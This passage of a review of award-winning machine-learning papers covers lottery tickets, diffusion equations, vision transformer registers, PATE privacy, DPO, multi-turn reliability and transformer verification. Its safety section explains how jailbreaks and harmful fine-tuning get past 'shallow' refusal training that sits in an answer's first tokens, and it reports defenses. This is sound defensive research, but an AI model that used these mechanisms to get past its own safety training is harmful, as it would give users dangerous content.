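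In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) turned to ImageNet, where the original procedure failed. Subnetworks of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network and only 0.3 points more accurate than the same subnetworks with new random weights. Resetting the weights to their values from about 5% of the way through training, instead of from the start, closed the gap with the full network.

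They linked the failure to chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. They trained two copies of a subnetwork with the examples in different orders, then tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the two results. At extreme levels of pruning, subnetworks reached full accuracy only if these in-between networks were accurate too. Some smaller networks passed this test from the start, while the ImageNet networks passed it only after some training.

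This limits the hypothesis considerably, since Frankle and Carbin had stated it for networks at their random starting point. Large networks might still contain winning tickets at that point that the procedure cannot find. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that researchers have found similar subnetworks in larger models, including transformers, by using the later reset point. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues found in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) that the hypothesis generally holds in Bayesian networks, which also estimate their own uncertainty.

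The hope of training networks with less computation has not come true. Researchers must first train the full network to find a ticket, and Frankle and Carbin had to train it 15 times or more in their experiments. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) still call the leading search method "computationally prohibitive" and propose another, whose advantage in accuracy is clearest when very few weights remain. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that the hypothesis broadly holds but has not led to a practical technique. They quote Frankle, who said in 2023 that he didn't think people should be working on lottery tickets as a research area.

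Recent work also raises the question of how special a ticket is. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained language models contain many usable subnetworks for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A randomly chosen subset of the weights reliably works if it is large enough. But these weights were already trained at length, so the result doesn't contradict Frankle and Carbin's finding about random starting weights.

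In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found that lottery tickets in their small artificial networks preserved initial patterns that were already close to the features the network eventually learned. After retraining, the same feature often reappeared in a different part of the network, which suggests that the exact weights matter less than the pattern.

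*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* shared the 2019 award with *Ordered Neurons*, a paper on language. In it, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018) ranked the memory units of a recurrent network so that erasing a high-ranking unit also erased all those below it. High-ranking units could then hold information about a whole sentence while lower ones tracked short phrases, and the network predicted words slightly better than a strong model of similar size. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models, and the mechanism can't be applied to them directly because they have no running memory of this kind.

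### Equations for adding and removing noise

By 2020 there were two main kinds of diffusion model, known as SMLD and DDPM, which each added noise to training images at a fixed series of levels. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, a 2021 winner, showed that both approximate continuous processes of the same form:

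dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, and t is time, which runs from 0 for a clean image to T for pure noise. The drift f(x, t) is the predictable part of the change, dw is a tiny random change, and g(t) sets the strength of that random change. In SMLD the drift is zero, so noise just accumulates. In DDPM the drift also shrinks the image toward zero, which keeps the spread of pixel values from growing too large.

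To generate an image, the model starts from random noise and follows a second equation backward from T to 0:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

In this equation dt is negative, because time runs backward, and dw̄ is again a tiny random change. The function pₜ(x) measures how probable x is among images with the amount of noise at time t. The score, ∇ₓ log pₜ(x), is the direction in which changing the pixels raises that probability fastest. The reverse equation therefore moves a noisy image toward more probable ones.

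The reverse equation dates from 1982. Its only unknown is the score, which Song and colleagues trained a network to estimate from images with known amounts of added noise. They then solved the equation in many small steps and used the score again after each step to correct errors.

They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. FID compares the average and spread of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. For the same amount of computation, the correction improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.88 to 3.62 with the SMLD process, but only from 3.24 to 3.21 with DDPM. The best model reached 2.20, a record at the time, but it also had an improved network design, so that result wasn't due to the equations alone.

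Song and colleagues also derived a version with no randomness after the starting noise:

dx = [f(x, t) − ½g(t)² ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)] dt

It produces the same distribution of images, and each starting point leads to exactly one image. This makes it possible to use faster solvers and calculate the probability the model assigns to a given image. The trained model can also fill in missing parts of a picture or color a black-and-white one without retraining.

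The framework has lasted well. The survey *Video Diffusion Models* (2024) lists it as one of the two most representative forms of score-based model. *Score-based Diffusion Models via Stochastic Differential Equations* (Tang and Zhao, 2024) is a tutorial on it that also covers consistency models, which aim to generate an image in one or a few steps. Flow-matching models are closely related to the framework's version without randomness. They also follow a smooth path from noise to data, but they learn the direction of movement directly instead of working it out from the score.

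### Spare tokens for image transformers

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a token, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, a 2024 winner, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, a strong vision transformer, worked poorly with a method for locating objects. About 2% of its tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens were mostly for patches in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbors.

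These outliers appeared only in the three largest of the six model sizes tested, and only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues checked what information the outliers held by training simple classifiers on single tokens. A classifier could identify a patch's position 22.8% of the time from an outlier, compared with 41.7% from a normal token. But outliers were much better for recognizing the whole image, with 79.1% accuracy on a test of aircraft types, compared with 17.1% for normal tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, and lose local detail as a result.

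Their remedy was to train the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, and they used four in their main experiments. The outliers disappeared in all three types of model they tested, but the gains varied:

| Test | Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
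| Image classification (ImageNet) | DINOv2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| Labeling every pixel (ADE20k) | DINOv2 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Locating objects (VOC 2007) | DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| Locating objects (VOC 2007) | DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| Locating objects (VOC 2007) | OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |

Higher scores are better throughout. The large improvements are in locating objects, the task that had exposed the problem, but OpenCLIP got slightly worse at it. So removing the outliers doesn't always help, even on the task where smooth maps of the image should matter most.

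Adding registers this way requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation for a large one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to add a register to an already trained model by giving it an extra token to hold the unusually large values. Using more than one such token made almost no difference.

The same paper examined a DINOv2 model trained with four registers and found that a single token could reproduce much of their combined effect on the other tokens. The two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.834, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. This suggests that trained registers may mainly serve to hold large values, though the match is far from exact. Darcet and colleagues had also found that ImageNet classification kept improving with more registers, so the extra ones may do something useful.

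Designers of new models can include registers from the start. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer, has four trained registers by default in every size. Its attention maps, which show how strongly the model links different parts of an image, are clearer than those of an older model. The paper credits this mainly to the registers together with a new way of encoding patch positions, so the comparison does not isolate the registers' effect.

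## What did the winners on safety, privacy and reliability find, and has it held up?

Three of the 39 winners are mainly about safety or privacy, meaning that they aim to keep a model from giving harmful answers or revealing personal data. One, from 2025, is about safety alignment, the training that makes a language model decline harmful requests. The other two, a 2017 paper on learning from private data and Papernot and Steinke's 2022 paper on hyperparameters, are about privacy. Including reliability would add at least a 2025 paper on the side effects of fine-tuning and a 2026 paper on long conversations.

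### Safety training that fades after a few tokens

At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared these probabilities in aligned and unaligned versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, to find where in an answer safety alignment changes a model.

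For each of 330 harmful instructions, they took a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests. Both versions of a model then read the same instruction and the same answer up to a given token. The researchers measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens v of P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

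Here P is the aligned model's probability distribution and Q is the unaligned model's. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. If P gives "I" 90% and "Sure" 10%, while Q gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.9 log 4.5 + 0.1 log 0.125, or about 1.15.

For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned version predicted the next tokens much as the unaligned version did. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment.

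The first few tokens of an answer can matter a lot because they steer the rest. The aligned Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions. Making the unaligned models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. So training could make a model look safe by changing little more than its first words.

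It also has little reason to change more. People who write example answers don't normally start with harmful advice and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself writes, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening to penalize. The probability of a harmful answer h₁, h₂, h₃, … to an instruction x is a product:

π(h₁, h₂, h₃, … | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

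Making the first factor tiny makes the whole product tiny, even if the second factor stays close to 1.

The diagnosis would explain why several known attacks succeed once they get a model past its opening refusal, and why a little more fine-tuning can undo safety training.

### Two ways to make alignment last

The first remedy was to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues compiled 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they trained it to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, even though the resulting text was incoherent. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to keep it useful.

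They tried this on the aligned Llama-2. The share of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when an answer already contained five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it contained 40. These tests closely resemble the training, so other kinds of attack better show how far the benefit extends. One such attack's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and another's fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's general abilities barely changed. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training.

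The second remedy addresses fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, so they designed an objective that restricts change there. Let pₜ be the probability that the model in training gives to token t of an example answer, and qₜ the probability that the original aligned model gives it. Fine-tuning then minimizes the average, over all examples, of

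−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(pₜ/qₜ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When fine-tuning starts, each token's probability, pₜ, equals its original probability, qₜ, and every token affects the model's weights as strongly as in ordinary fine-tuning. As pₜ rises above qₜ, the token's effect weakens, and it weakens faster when βₜ is larger. βₜ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, its effect is 48% of normal at the first position, 2% at the next four and 89% after that.

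The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary objective | Restricted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Harmful examples | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries of dialogues | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Summaries of dialogues | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
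| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Math problems | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Math problems | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The restriction worked well against harmful data, but Gemma had hardly needed it on ordinary data. With the restriction, both models learned their new tasks about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, except that Llama-2 solved 37.4% of the math problems instead of 41.7%.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could impose this objective, but it offers no protection for a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever fine-tunes that model picks the objective.

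Qi and colleagues wrote that their methods may not be a perfect defense and that attackers might adapt to them. They added that shallow alignment does not explain every weakness, and that a higher KL divergence shows only that two models differ, not which is safer. One of them, Prateek Mittal, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defenses.

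### Is alignment really shallow?

Later papers have mostly accepted that safety alignment is shallow and looked for the cause. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute it to how language models learn in general. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive a training signal from many parts of an answer, while later tokens receive a weaker one. If this is right, shallowness should appear under all the usual alignment methods. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a larger role to what it calls autoregressive consistency, roughly a model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written. On this account, models may also have weaknesses unrelated to the opening tokens.

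Safety training can be "shallow" and still affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, a baseline method lowered each token's log-probability by an average of 3.3, and a method that trains in stages lowered it by 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, even the baseline made a typical token in that range about 27 times less likely.

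Models may also retain the information they need to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a strong signal of harm inside models well into their answers. It triggered refusals by inserting, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This is consistent with the original measurements, which covered the words a model produces and not what it represents internally.

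*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before replying, instead of trying to spread safety through the whole answer. The trained model differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, and most near the decision. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on one early step, although the training also made the replies themselves harder to corrupt.

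The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about a broader version of the idea, that training after pretraining changes a model's refusals more easily than its knowledge and reasoning. It finds evidence compatible with this in selected models, but no proof that such training affects only style. The original comparisons were also limited to two families of models with about seven billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

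### Learning from private data by vote

A network trained on medical records may memorize some of them, and an attacker might then recover them from the network. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method called Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). The paper won an award in 2017.

PATE splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" network on each. The teachers then vote on labels for public examples, and a "student" network learns from the public examples and the winning labels. Only the student is released, and it never sees the private data. To hide the influence of any one teacher, PATE adds random noise to the votes. If nⱼ teachers choose label j, the winning label is the one with the highest

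nⱼ + Lap(1/γ)

where Lap(1/γ) is a random number, positive or negative, with an average size of 1/γ. A smaller γ therefore means more noise and more privacy, although one sentence in the paper has this backward.

Suppose 250 teachers classify a handwritten digit and γ is 0.05, so the noise added to each count averages 20 votes in size. If 220 vote for "7" and 30 for "1", noise of −12 and +9 changes the counts to 208 and 39, and "7" still wins. One person's data can affect only one teacher, and moving one vote would almost never change this result. If the teachers split 126 to 124, moving one vote could produce a tie, but the noise is so much larger than the gap that each digit has about an even chance of winning with or without that change. The result therefore reveals little about any one person.

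Differential privacy makes this precise. For any two sets of data d and d′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[output from d is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from d′ is in S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the student reached 98.00% accuracy with ε = 2.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An earlier method that builds privacy into the training algorithm had reached 97% with ε = 8. On photographs of house numbers, the student reached 90.66% with ε = 8.19 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

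The house-number guarantee, with ε = 8.19, is much weaker than it may look. Ignoring the small δ, one training example can make an output up to about 3,600 times as likely, compared with about 7.7 times at ε = 2.04. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be far smaller.

Part of the improvement came from calculating the privacy loss more precisely. A simpler calculation for the MNIST student gives ε of about 5.8. Papernot and colleagues got a lower figure by showing that a vote reveals little private information when the teachers strongly agree. The privacy loss also stops growing once the student has been trained, however many people use it.

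PATE's privacy guarantee has a mathematical proof, so the main question since then has been how widely the method is useful. It needs public examples similar to the private ones, and enough private data to train many good teachers. The follow-up *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* noted that tests had covered only simple classification tasks and aimed to extend the method to larger ones. Voting is also less suited to generating text, since teachers would rarely produce exactly the same sentence.

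### Why training against bad answers can hurt good ones

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. If training runs too long, both answers can become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), a 2025 winner, explained this by a "squeezing effect". Because probabilities must add up to 1, lowering the probability of one answer frees probability for others, and if that answer was already unlikely, most of it goes to whichever answer was most likely before. For example, suppose four answers have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. In a simple model that adjusts each answer's score directly, one large training step to make the last answer less likely changes these to about 95.8%, 2.8%, 1.3% and 0.2%. If the 6% answer was the better one in the pair, it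 has lost more than half its probability.

Other researchers have found much the same. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports that probability can even move to answers with the opposite meaning, and *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a remedy. But the mathematical account describes a single training step, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions that pressure toward good answers may alter the effect over a whole run.

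### Tasks that unfold over a conversation

Tests of language models usually give the whole task at once, while real users often add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by splitting about 600 instructions into pieces. In one split math problem, the user first asks how much profit Josh made on a house, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages, so a model that answers before the last message has to guess.

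The instructions asked models to write Python functions, database queries or commands for other software, solve elementary math problems, describe tables, or summarize documents. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of an instruction per turn. The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each format.

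Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several turns. Putting all the pieces into a single message gave 95.1% of the original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The scoring favored the conversations, because a model could answer more than once and receive credit for its best attempt.

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to unreliability. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

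This contrast comes partly from how aptitude and unreliability are defined, because four of the six tasks give only 0 or 100 points. If a model goes from solving a problem in all ten attempts to solving it in six, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. The overall drop in scores is therefore stronger evidence than the split between aptitude and reliability.

The models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. In the preprint, Laban and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four tasks when it got the full instructions at once and 59.1 when they were split across turns. Reminders made up only part of the difference. Repeating all earlier pieces at every turn raised the lower score to 65.3, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6. The researchers advise users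 to collect their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

The simulated users never changed their minds or gave up, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse. They also tested only English text and tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out creative writing.

Newer models have improved, but how much depends on the test. Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) compared showing models all the answer choices at once with spreading them over several turns of a medical dialogue. When the choices were spread out, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage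 points, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a larger drop using real patients' questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on the next ones. But follow-up questions may be harder than first ones, whereas Laban's team kept the task the same.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same problem with questions that require combining several facts. Letting models look up documents improved their answers but did not remove the loss, partly because splitting a question changed which documents the search found.

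### The difficulty of checking a transformer

Formal verification means proving how a model behaves on every possible input instead of testing a sample. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), a 2026 winner, proved that this can be extremely hard even for simple properties. A small transformer can describe some patterns so compactly that an equivalent recurrent network would have to be exponentially larger. The shortest input that fits such a pattern can be doubly exponentially long, and in the worst case, just deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all takes memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size.
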